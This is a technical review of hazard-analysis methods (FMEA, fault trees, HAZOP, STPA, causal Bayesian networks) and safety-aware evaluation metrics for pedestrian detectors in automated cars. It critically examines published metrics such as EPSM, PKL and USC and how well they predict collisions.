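The best-known forward method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies FMEA to vehicle cameras and divides the method into four stages. Analysts list the ways a component can fail, determine the causes and effects of each, rank the failures by risk, and act on the worst.

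For the detector, the failure mode in the table should be "misses a pedestrian for 17 or more frames in a row", because "misses a pedestrian" is too vague. The car covers a metre per frame and needs a little over 8 metres to stop, so, ignoring any processing delay, it can avoid the person only if the detector finds them by the 17th frame. The analysts would then enter possible causes (few umbrellas in the training data, poor light, labelling mistakes), judge how often each occurs, and choose remedies. Burton's example requirement is that the detector correctly find each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of *N* images. He leaves *N* open, but at this speed and distance it can be at most 17.

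A fault tree runs the other way. Its top event is the accident or hazard, and analysts ask repeatedly what could have produced it. They join the answers with AND where all the conditions must hold and with OR where one is enough. If the car also has lidar, part of the tree might look like this:

- The car hits a pedestrian in its lane, if a pedestrian is there AND the car does not brake in time.
  - The car does not brake in time if the brakes fail OR the planner misjudges the situation OR the pedestrian is missing from the object list.
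    - The pedestrian is missing from the list if the camera detector misses them for too long AND the lidar does not report them either.

The forward analysis would not have reached the brakes, because it started from the detector. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Safety* recommends alternating between forward and backward analysis. Engineers can use FMEA to find hazards that a wrong prediction could create, then look for other causes of the same hazards.

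Engineers can also use fault trees to calculate probabilities, but the usual calculation assumes that the events at the bottom are independent. Suppose the camera loses a pedestrian for too long in one encounter in 1,000, and the lidar does so in one in 100. If these failures are independent, both sensors fail in one encounter in 100,000. But suppose all the failures happen in heavy rain, which accounts for 5 percent of encounters. In rain, the camera fails in one encounter in 50 and the lidar in one in five. Even if the failures are independent during rain, both sensors fail in one rainy encounter in 250, or one encounter in 5,000 overall, which is 20 times the rate calculated from the tree. The independence assumption is especially poor for pedestrians with umbrellas, because they are more common in rain.

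### Guide words and control loops

FMEA and fault trees need analysts who can already imagine what might go wrong. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, helps analysts think of possible failures. They list the parameters of each part of a system, combine every parameter with fixed guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of", and ask what each combination could mean. For example, "less" with light intensity suggests an underexposed image, and "part of" with a pedestrian suggests someone half hidden by an umbrella.

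System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, is a method for finding unsafe interactions, including those in which no component breaks. Analysts draw the system as control loops and ask when it would be unsafe for a controller to omit an action, perform it when it should not, mistime it, or stop it too soon. For example, a car could stop braking too soon if it begins to brake for a pedestrian and the detector then loses them. After ten empty frames, the tracker deletes the pedestrian, as its designers intended, to suppress false alarms. With no pedestrian left to avoid, the planner releases the brakes. The tracker and planner both met their specifications, so a failure analysis of either one could easily have missed the problem.

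According to *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025), ISO 21448 recommends STPA together with cause tree analysis, an adaptation of fault trees, and statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. Gansch and colleagues object that such methods become too abstract or depend on assumptions that do not hold once a system contains artificial intelligence. The criticism that they are too abstract seems fair for STPA. It can show that wrong feedback from a detector would be dangerous and suggest constraints on the planner, such as not releasing the brakes merely because the detector no longer reports an object, but it has no special means of finding out which pedestrians the detector will miss.

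### Burton's table for a pedestrian detector

Burton gives an excerpt from a possible forward analysis of a pedestrian detector. Each row links a type of error to an insufficiency and a cause, then to countermeasures and the metrics (in brackets here) for checking whether those countermeasures work.

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
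| Wrong class | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification, lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of a model of the ODD) | None listed |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated outputs | Temperature scaling (remaining error and accuracy rates) | None listed |
| Miss | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training (robustness to attacks and perturbations) | Robustness certificates (certifiable perturbation strength) |
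| Miss | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification, lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of a model of the ODD) | Comparison with other sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
| False positive | Reliance on accidental regularities | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set (conceptual disentanglement) | Plausibility checks (diagnostic coverage) |
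| False positive | Lack of generalisation | Distributional shift | None listed | Out-of-distribution detection (diagnostic coverage) |

Temperature scaling calibrates a network's confidence by dividing its raw outputs by a constant. The remaining error rate is the share of outputs that are confident but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that are confident and right. Adversarial training also trains the network on images altered to mislead it. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size would alter the output for a given image. Conceptual disentanglement describes how separately a network represents different concepts, such as a bear and the snow behind it. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data. Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of errors that a measure used during operation detects.

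None of these metrics is mAP, and they differ in how directly they measure dangerous errors. Diagnostic coverage counts errors, so an engineer can use it to estimate how many go undetected. Coverage of the ODD only describes the data, so a detector may miss people under umbrellas at night even if its training set includes such scenes. Robustness certificates are also hard to use in practice. According to *Safety*, checking a single prediction can take as much computation as running the model several thousand times, and a car's detector has a tenth of a second per frame.

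Burton uses the table's rows together to decide which errors to accept. Because false positives are easier to catch later than misses, he would let a detector produce more false positives if that reduced misses. The table is a worked example of this reasoning. It contains no measurements, and Burton did not apply it to a particular detector.

### The same miss, two remedies

Two of Burton's rows concern misses, which produce the same output, no box, but need very different remedies. Suppose a detector misses two pedestrians for 25 frames, one carrying an umbrella under a street lamp and the other wearing a black coat on an unlit road. The pedestrian with the umbrella is clearly visible in the image, but the training set contained few similar examples, so collecting more and retraining will probably help. The pedestrian in the black coat hardly differs from the background because the camera's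 exposure was too short. More training images of black coats would not recover the missing detail, so the car needs a better camera, a sensor that does not rely on visible light, or a lower speed at night.

The error could also come from the labels. If annotators followed an instruction to mark only people with visible faces, new umbrella images labeled under the same instruction would teach the detector to repeat the mistake. A team that relied only on TIDE's "missed" category could spend months collecting data when the problem is in the camera.

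An attacker can also create the triggering condition. *Safety* describes an experiment in which a few stickers on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) therefore propose using a single procedure to examine the limitations of neural networks both as hazards and as weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

### A year with a list of guide words

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), one of the most thorough attempts to apply these methods to computer vision, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues set out to list everything that can make an image hard for an algorithm. They chose HAZOP over FMEA and fault trees because it works with little prior knowledge of the system and its guide words help analysts think of new problems.

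One group of researchers divided the path of information from the scene to the algorithm into seven parts: light sources, the medium that light travels through, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. These parts have 52 parameters in total. The group added ten guide words, such as "close" and "temporal periodic", to the seven standard ones, and combined all 17 with every parameter. At least three members worked through each part, and the work took a year. The 884 combinations produced 947 meaningful entries, since one combination can suggest several problems. For instance, "no" applied to an object's texture describes a blank surface, on which an algorithm cannot match points between two images.

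Six experts then applied the list to stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant to the task and looked for them in three public datasets.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found, out of 289 |
|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 |

Even the KITTI dataset, which contains real street scenes, covered only about a quarter of the relevant hazards, so an algorithm could score well on it without being tested on the rest.

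The experts also outlined the hazards they found, and Zendel and colleagues compared the error rate inside the outlines with the rate across the whole image, using six stereo algorithms on each dataset. The rate was higher inside the outlines in all 18 comparisons, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23. To check whether the small size of the outlined areas explained the difference, the team also tested randomly placed boxes of equal size, which had about the same error rate as the full image.

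The experiment shows that experts with a checklist can identify places where algorithms do worse than usual. It measured errors in distance rather than missed pedestrians, and it did not test whether the checklist could explain an individual error. The KITTI results are less certain because only 46 percent of the pixels had usable ground truth. Inside the outlines only 37 percent did, because reflections and very dark surfaces disturb the laser scanner that supplied it. Missing ground truth could make a test set look easier than real driving.

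### Analysing classes and development steps

Other adaptations change what analysts examine. Rick Salay and colleagues introduced CFMEA, a version of FMEA for classification, in 2019. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as able to identify failure modes and levels of risk in perception models. Focusing on classes makes sense because confusions differ in their effects. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the planner still treats the object as a vulnerable person who may move, but predicts the wrong speed. If it labels the pedestrian as a lamp post, the planner has no basis for predicting movement. A missed detection fits this scheme less well because it can be included only as a confusion with the background.

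Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies FMEA to model development. Torc, which develops self-driving lorries, divides the process into eleven steps, starting with data requests and collection, and looks for ways each can go wrong. A data request that omits umbrellas would be a failure mode in the first step. This approach gets closer to Burton's "cause" column than an analysis of the finished detector can, although Torc's account of its own method is not independent. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) revised guide-word analysis in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* on the grounds that machine learning creates difficulties the original method did not have to handle.

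### When brighter images make things worse

All these methods record what experts believe about causes. Test data can also mislead engineers. Gansch and colleagues constructed an example in which engineers who interpret the data in an obvious way make a detector worse.

In their example, a camera-based detector misses 5.5 percent of objects overall but only 4.8 percent of brightly lit ones. An engineer might conclude that the software should brighten every image before the detector sees it. But weather affects both the light and the detector, and bright images mostly come from sunny days:

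| Weather | Share of all images | Share of bright images | Miss rate in bright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 82.5% | 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 2.5% | 10.5% |

The observed miss rate weights the last column by the weather in bright images:

P(miss | bright) = 0.825 × 4.0% + 0.15 × 8.0% + 0.025 × 10.5% ≈ 4.8%

Brightening an image does not stop the rain. To predict the effect of brightening everything, the engineer has to keep the weather as it is:

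P(miss | do(bright)) = 0.6 × 4.0% + 0.3 × 8.0% + 0.1 × 10.5% ≈ 5.9%

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation for the result of setting a variable rather than observing it. Gansch and colleagues modelled a correction that brightens only some images, and in their model the miss rate rose from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. A correction towards medium brightness, which the causal calculation supports, lowered it to 5.39 percent.

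The calculation uses a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, plus a table for each variable of its probabilities given every combination of values of its direct causes. Unlike a fault tree, the network allows one condition to influence several others and a cause to make an effect more likely without guaranteeing it.

The team also compared a network and a fault tree for a system with two sensors, which rarely misses an object unless both sensors miss it. Small objects and occlusion affect the first sensor, and dense traffic and distance affect the second. Dense traffic also causes occlusion, but the fault tree ignores this link. The fault tree implies that removing dense traffic would eliminate every miss, while in the network it cuts misses by a factor of 3.6. A comparison of observed cases suggests that removing occlusion would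 cut misses by a factor of 2.5, but the causal calculation gives 2.0, because unoccluded objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic. Heavy occlusion and dense traffic together raise the miss rate to 32 times its level when both are absent, so that combination is an obvious candidate for targeted tests.

Gansch and colleagues made up the probabilities, and they say the approach still needs to be validated with data from a real system. The brightness example shows that mistaking correlation for cause can lead to a harmful change, but not how often real perception teams make that mistake or how large the effect is.

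### No faulty line to find

A programmer who traces the wrong speed to its source finds a line of code and corrects it. In a neural network, the umbrella problem lies somewhere among millions of parameters, and retraining may change them all. Burton's terms can obscure this difficulty. "Lack of generalisation" appears in half the rows of his table, for wrong classes, misses and false positives alike, but it is close to circular as an explanation because it means little more than that the model fails on some inputs it did not learn to handle.

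Engineers can trace a perception error to a fault without finding a faulty line of code. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as a judged or hypothesised cause, and they point out that most faults left in large programs are elusive because rare combinations of conditions activate them. Engineers can still test a hypothesised cause in a neural network. If the misses came from a lack of umbrella images in the training data, then adding 500 of them and retraining should reduce misses on new umbrella scenes, and adding 500 ordinary images should not. The team would have to train each version several times because chance affects the result. This takes more work than correcting a line of code, but it tests the cause that the engineer can change.

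Incomplete lists of causes are harder to address. *Safety* states that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard and cause. Experts spent a year on the CV-HAZOP list, which had 947 entries in 2015, but Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, put it at about 1,500. Zendel and colleagues had expected the list to grow and published it so that others could add to it. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). A list of causes cannot do that alone, so engineers also need tests that might expose unlisted causes.

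Even the data-driven methods rely on expert judgement. Gansch and colleagues want experts to draw the arrows in the causal diagram and data to supply the probabilities, because people estimate probabilities poorly and data alone rarely show which way an arrow points. The result therefore depends on whether the experts draw the diagram correctly. If they had left the weather out of the brightness example, the causal calculation would have returned the same misleading 4.8 percent as before and supported the same harmful correction. More data would not have revealed the mistake, but testing the correction on recorded images from all kinds of weather could have.

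Burton asks for both engineering judgement and measured correlations between causes, model properties and failures. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, had already identified factors that influence a learned component's uncertainty, as a first step towards measuring their effects. Measured causal effects from real vehicles still seem scarce. Pavlitska and colleagues go further, claiming in 2026 that nobody has systematically studied the risks from neural networks' limitations in driving, which is too sweeping given CV-HAZOP and the work that followed it.

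*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW combined qualitative analysis with Bayesian statistics for its first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. The framework covers performance limitations and insufficient specifications as well as faults, and it supported the system's regulatory approval.

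## Can a metric be made to count errors by how dangerous they are?

Two detectors can have the same recall even if only one of them loses a person in the car's path for long enough that the car hits them. A safety-aware metric should score the two detectors differently, because it weights or selects errors by their likely effect on safety. Some of these metrics weight each object by how soon and how hard the car might hit it. Others measure how much a planner's decisions change when it receives the detections instead of the true objects, and still others check whether a predicted box covers the side of the object that faces the car.

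All of these metrics are computed offline, on recorded data, which makes them quick to compute. The alternative is a closed-loop test, in which the car acts on its own detections and so changes what its sensors record next. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed about four minutes to compute a detector's offline scores and three days to test it in a driving simulator. The time saved is useful only if detectors with better scores also crash less often.

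### Weighting objects by a possible collision

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) propose a single score between 0 and 1 in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*. They posted the paper online in December 2025 but had presented it at a conference in 2020, which is why the detectors they tested are so old.

The metric needs the type, position and speed of every labelled object, as well as the car's own speed and braking ability. It starts from two ordinary measures:

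MODA = 1 − (misses + false positives) / labelled objects

MODP = average IoU of the matched boxes

The detection score *S*_D is the mean of the two. A similar score *S*_T covers the tracker. The final score is the weighted sum *S* = *w*_D × *S*_D + *w*_T × *S*_T.

Volk and colleagues then adjust these scores for danger. They reduce the IoU of a box that fits a nearby object badly. They also measure how long the detector takes to find an object after it enters the danger zone. A delay of up to 0.1 seconds does not lower the score, and a delay longer than the car's braking time reduces it to zero.

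The largest adjustment concerns missed objects. The software predicts where the car and every labelled object will be over the next 1.1 braking times. A missed object is safety-critical if it comes closer to the car than a safety distance taken from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for careful driving. The software then multiplies the frame's score by a factor for the worst such object:

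| Likely result of hitting the missed object | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| High probability of death | 0 |

In one KITTI scene with nine labelled objects, for example, a detector found five and produced no false positives. Its precision was 100 percent and its recall 56 percent. One of the missed objects was a cyclist in the danger zone, so the safety score was zero. (Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in the recording to make a collision possible.)

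They also compared three detectors on KITTI recordings and on simulated roads:

| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: safety score | Motorway: mAP | Motorway: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On KITTI, Faster-RCNN has a higher mAP than YOLOv3 but a slightly lower safety score. On the motorway, RRC has the worst mAP but the best safety score. Volk and colleagues explain that RRC found the fewest objects overall but the most of those relevant to a collision.

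That may be true, but the score doesn't establish it. RRC's recall of 0.04 and precision of 0.89 imply a MODA of about 0.035, which can contribute at most about 0.02 to the safety score of 0.19. Nearly all the rest must come from MODP, which covers only the objects that the detector found. A detector that finds only 4 percent of the objects on a motorway can therefore raise its score by drawing tight boxes around them. The published tables do not list how many critical objects each detector missed.

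### EPSM and the lane

Gamerdinger and colleagues, who belong to the same group at the University of Tübingen, revised the design in EPSM. They argue that late detections and possible collisions are strongly correlated, so a metric should not count both. They also found RSS distances a poor guide to which objects matter in critical situations. EPSM gives each missed object a weight

*W* = *C* × *I*

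where *C* is its criticality and *I* the severity of a collision with it, both between 0 and 1. For vehicles, the criticality depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

*C* = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

A collision one second away gives a criticality of about 0.99, and one four seconds away gives 0.01. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and the highest value counts. A pedestrian has a criticality of 1 within the distance they could walk in four seconds. For severity, EPSM uses statistical models fitted to accident records that take inputs such as impact speed and a pedestrian's age.

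The object score is

*S*_obj = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …) / (16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

with the most dangerous object first, so that many good detections cannot easily outweigh one grave miss. The *w* terms have to be zero for objects that the detector found, or a perfect detector could not score 1.

A separate lane score covers how far ahead the system detects the lane, how far the detected lane lies from the true one, and how fast the car might hit oncoming traffic if the detected lane extends into the oncoming lane. EPSM combines the object and lane scores with a formula that gives more weight to the lower one. An object score of 0.2 and a perfect lane score give about 0.30, whereas a plain average would give 0.60. A last step adjusts the result for errors that affect each other. For example, missing a vehicle in the next lane matters less if the car has located its own lane correctly,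 and more if it has mistaken the next lane for its own.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 accident scenarios (4,995 frames) from the DeepAccident dataset. In one scenario, a car approaches a junction and doesn't detect a vehicle coming from the left. As the vehicles converge over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all scenarios, F1 averaged 0.97 and the final EPSM score averaged 0.55.

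These figures show that the formula responds to danger as its designers intended. They provide little evidence about real detectors, because the team generated the detections with a statistical model of a lidar sensor, which let them control the errors. The team also did not test whether the score predicts which systems crash.

### Comparing the planner's decisions

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) derive the importance of an error from its effect on a planner instead of choosing weights by hand. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and the objects from the last two seconds. For each of 16 moments over the next four seconds, it returns the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of the ground. They trained it on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories in nuScenes, so it imitates human drivers.

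To score a detector, they run the planner once with the true objects *o*\* and once with the detector's output *A*(*s*), and compare the two sets of probabilities:

PKL = Σ *D*_KL( *p*(*x* | *o*\*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *A*(*s*)) )

The sum runs over the future moments, and *x* is the car's position. PKL stands for planning KL-divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution *Q* departs from another, *P*:

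*D*_KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

A perfect detector scores zero, and higher values are worse. Suppose, to simplify, that the car can only stop or drive on:

| Error | Probability of stopping, true objects | Probability of stopping, detections | *D*_KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person in the lane | 90% | 5% | 2.4 |
| Missed person on the pavement | 5% | 4% | 0.001 |
| False positive in an empty lane | 5% | 90% | 2.0 |

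PKL separates the two missed people, but it gives the false positive nearly the same score as the missed person in the lane, because it measures how much the plan changes rather than how much harm would follow. Consistent with this, when Philion and colleagues ranked scenes by PKL for MEGVII, then a leading detector, most of the worst-scoring scenes contained false positives close to the car. In the worst one, a false positive made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, so the planner expected the car to stop.

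In another experiment, they removed five vehicles at a time from the true objects in each scene. PKL rose when the missing vehicles were closer or faster, while the nuScenes detection score hardly changed. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79 percent of 730 responses.

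The 79 percent applies only to 75 scenes that the team picked because the two metrics disagreed. Some workers also misunderstood the task. A few wrote that the car had hit something when it had only misplaced an object. Philion and colleagues report these comments themselves and do not want PKL to be the only measure. In one scene they describe, the detector reported several nonexistent people while the car waited at a light. The scene received one of the detector's best PKL scores, although a robotaxi looking for its passenger would need to detect people on the pavement correctly.

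### Checking the side that faces the car

Suppose a truck's rear is 10 metres ahead. One detector places the truck 2 metres too close and another places it 2 metres too far away. The two position errors are the same size, but the second detector's box leaves out the rear of the truck, which then lies in space that the planner treats as free.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, turn this difference into a metric. USC stands for "uncompromising spatial constraints", and the team published the final version at a conference in 2024. The inputs are a predicted box *P* and the true box *G* that it matches. In the view from the car, the predicted box should completely cover the true one:

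IoGT = area(*P* ∩ *G*) / area(*G*)

A box can pass this check although it is too far away, if it is also too large. The second check therefore looks at the scene from above and compares distances from the car at three points: the closest point of the box and the outermost corners on the left and right, as seen from the car. For each point, the metric divides the true distance by the predicted distance, but never lets the ratio exceed 1. The average distance ratio (ADR) is the geometric mean of the three ratios, and

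USC = IoGT × ADR

If the predicted box covers the truck in the car's view, placing it too close gives a USC of 1, and placing it 2 metres too far away gives about 0.83. (Anyone who implements the metric should take the formula from this paper. The team's 2026 paper prints "max" in the ADR where its own description requires "min".)

To rank detectors, Liao and colleagues average USC over the matched boxes of each class and then over the classes, which gives mAUSC. They then average mAUSC with the nuScenes detection score (NDS) to get USC-NDS. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector PGD had better mAP and NDS than its predecessor FCOS3D, but a lower mAUSC. Among the lidar detectors, CenterPoint and SSN showed a similar reversal. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more detectors. PGD again did worse than expected from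 its ordinary scores, as did BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar.

Because mAUSC covers only matched boxes, missing a pedestrian altogether does not lower it. Misses affect USC-NDS only through mAP, which makes up half of NDS and a quarter of USC-NDS. A missed pedestrian therefore counts half as much in USC-NDS, the safety metric, as in ordinary NDS. It also counts the same whether the pedestrian is 5 or 40 metres ahead.

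The 2026 paper also evaluates cars that share data with roadside sensors at a junction near Munich. With lidar alone, the shared data raised mAP for objects visible from the car from 57.0 to 67.5 percent. Under a stricter matching rule that gives more weight to the near side of each object, mAP was 55.1 percent without the shared data and 55.8 percent with it. The gain nearly disappeared because the shared data tended to place vehicles slightly too far from the car.

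### Do the scores predict collisions?

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) examined whether offline scores predict how well end-to-end models drive. These models turn camera images directly into driving commands. The mean squared error between a model's commands and an expert's correlated only very weakly with how well the model drove in a simulator, and two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. A measure that counted only large relative errors picked out 10 of the 12 best-driving models, compared with 6 for the squared error.

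Detectors were easier to judge offline. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator, driving each over 36 routes in the same car with the same tracker and planner. They correlated the detectors' offline scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. A correlation of 1 would mean that the detectors lie exactly on a line when one measure is plotted against the other.

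| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Difference between final planned positions | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Plain average precision, which much of the safety literature criticises, predicted collisions very well. Weighting it by the inverse of each object's distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study. This simple form of danger weighting has better support than the more elaborate metrics. However, the weighting also weakened the correlation with the driving score, because it favours cautious cars that finish less of the route.

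The measures that compare planned paths did worst at predicting collisions. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, but it is related to these measures. According to *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), a smoothed version of PKL for a planner that returns a single plan has an upper bound that depends on the squared distance between the two plans. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL distances for a related reason: they assume randomness in the controller or the data, which is not always there. PKL might still do better than the distance measures with a planner that returns probabilities, but the survey of Turk workers is not enough evidence that it would.

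The high correlations partly reflect the choice of detectors. Schreier and colleagues wanted a wide spread of quality, so they used two versions of each of eight designs, one with only half the training. Almost any sensible score will rank a good detector above a half-trained one. A manufacturer usually has to choose between two good detectors, and a correlation across the whole range of quality is weak evidence that a score can guide that choice.

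Liao and colleagues ran a closed-loop test of USC in another simulator. A car drives itself to a parking space while a pedestrian crosses its path. The car brakes fully if it detects an object within its braking distance. They tested 12 versions of camera detectors in 100 runs each, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the light.

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
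| NDS | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| USC-NDS | 0.925 |

With 12 data points, the usual 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS and from 0.75 to 0.98 for USC-NDS. Even these are too narrow, because ten of the twelve detectors are fine-tuned versions of PGD and so not independent. The test also suits the metric, because USC does not penalise boxes that are too close, and such boxes prevent collisions by making the car brake sooner. Neither the metric nor the test penalises needless braking, which would be a drawback on a road with traffic behind the car.

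Both studies depend on simulators, whose images may be easier than real ones. All four detectors tested on *nuCarla* (2025), a CARLA dataset in the nuScenes format, scored much higher there than on nuScenes, partly because nuCarla leaves out two rare and difficult classes.

### Fewer collisions from an end-to-end model

In an end-to-end model such as SparseDrive, detection and planning are parts of one network that engineers train together, so a change to how it learns detection can also alter its driving. In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues added a term to SparseDrive's detection loss that gives each point of a true object the weight

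(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

With α = 4 and an object centred 10 metres from the car, a point 8 metres away has a weight of about 2.4 and a point 12 metres away has a weight of about 0.5. The model therefore learns to place the near side more accurately than the far side.

| Training | NDS | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 52.43 | 0.111% |
| Added term, α = 2 | 51.68 | 0.086% |
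| Added term, α = 4 | 51.46 | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by nearly 30 percent, even though the ordinary score, NDS, also fell. If this holds up, it is the most interesting result in the paper, because a team that selected models by NDS would have picked the one with the most collisions.

But these collision rates come from recorded nuScenes data, not a closed-loop test. The software checks the planned path against the recorded positions of other road users, who cannot react to it. The validation set has only about 6,000 labelled frames, so if the rate is a share of frames, the number with a collision fell from about seven to about five. The team averaged each result over ten training runs, which helps, but did not report how much the runs differed.

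The same paper tries to convert a detection score into crashes. It starts from a junction with an assumed 5.48 collisions a year and asks how many roadside sensors would prevent if they raised the score by 7.5 points. The calculation is

−0.8 × (√5.48 / 5) × 7.5 ≈ −2.8

and the answer is about 2.7 collisions a year. The −0.8 is a correlation that the team chose in view of the parking simulation, and the 5 is a typical spread of detection scores. The √5.48 is the spread in yearly collisions that chance alone would produce at one junction even if every car had the same detector, so it contains no information about the effect of better detection. For a junction with one collision a year, the formula predicts that the sensors would prevent 1.2. Liao and colleagues say that the analysis relies on strong assumptions and call it an initial estimate. It is better to read it as a warning that a correlation,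 however high, is not a conversion rate.

### Whose planner, whose weights?

PKL depends on the planner used to compute it. If the planner would have driven on regardless of a pedestrian, missing the pedestrian does not change the plan, so PKL does not penalize the detector. An error in the planner can thus hide an error in the detector. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based metric, accepts that scores change with the planner but does not consider this necessarily a drawback. It recommends that engineers first verify the planner on benchmarks, in simulation or on the road, and compare only scores from the same planner. This is reasonable for a manufacturer concerned with one car. However, a new version of the planner then makes the old scores obsolete, and a public ranking of detectors holds only for the planner used to produce it.

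Metrics without a planner depend on numbers that somebody chose. Volk and colleagues set the factor for serious injuries at 0.5 because they divided the range from 0 to 1 into steps. EPSM replaces some of these choices with accident statistics, which is a real improvement, but the thresholds that turn the statistics into a score can undo it. For a pedestrian of age *A* whom a car hits at speed *V*, EPSM takes the probability of death or serious injury to be

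*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), with *z* = −2.9893 + 0.0013*V*² + 0.0286*A*

Suppose Detector B's car hits a 40-year-old at 36 km/h. The formula gives a probability of 46 percent, assuming *V* is in km/h, as the size of the coefficients suggests. EPSM treats any probability below 50 percent as no harm to the person and keeps the severity below 0.4. If this pedestrian is the only critical object and the lane detection is perfect, the final score stays above 0.6. The paper's label for scores from 0.6 to 0.8 is "good, low risk of bodywork damage".

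A score of 0.5 is labelled "good" in the earlier metric and "bad" in EPSM, although both papers describe it as a low probability of minor injuries. Neither paper links the score bands to observed injuries.

Volk and colleagues defend the single number by arguing that several separate scores do not allow a quick evaluation. Quick comparison is useful during development, but a single number again lets an average hide rare failures. A detector that scores 1 in 99 frames and 0 in the frame where it misses a cyclist averages 0.99, which counts as "excellent" under the earlier metric. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), developers who use PKL report the mean and the median over all frames. The median would not change however bad the worst few frames became. A list of those frames would be more useful to a safety engineer than either figure.

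A list of dangerous frames still would not explain what caused the errors. Volk and colleagues' metric would give the pedestrian under the umbrella and the one in the black coat the same factor if the car hit them at the same speed, although the first error calls for more training data and the second for a better sensor. USC comes closest to a diagnosis. A low ADR means that boxes lie too far away, which engineers can correct by changing the training. The other metrics can help decide which errors to investigate first, and in an FMEA a severity calculated from speed and position is a better starting point than a guess.

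Nobody has yet shown how high any of these scores must be. Liao and colleagues began their work on USC with this problem, because European law requires developers to demonstrate an appropriate level of performance, but left the threshold to future work. Engineers also cannot check a USC-NDS of 65 percent against an acceptance criterion such as a maximum number of failures per hour, because the score is not a rate over time or distance.

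## How can a detector's miss rate be turned into a crash probability?

An acceptance criterion for an automated car limits crashes per hour or per kilometre, but a detector test gives the share of objects missed per frame. A safety case that contains both figures needs an argument linking them, and *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found no such argument in earlier templates. For example, a template by Bloomfield and colleagues did not work out how the detector's performance affects the crash rate. Its sample claims were that the car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them.

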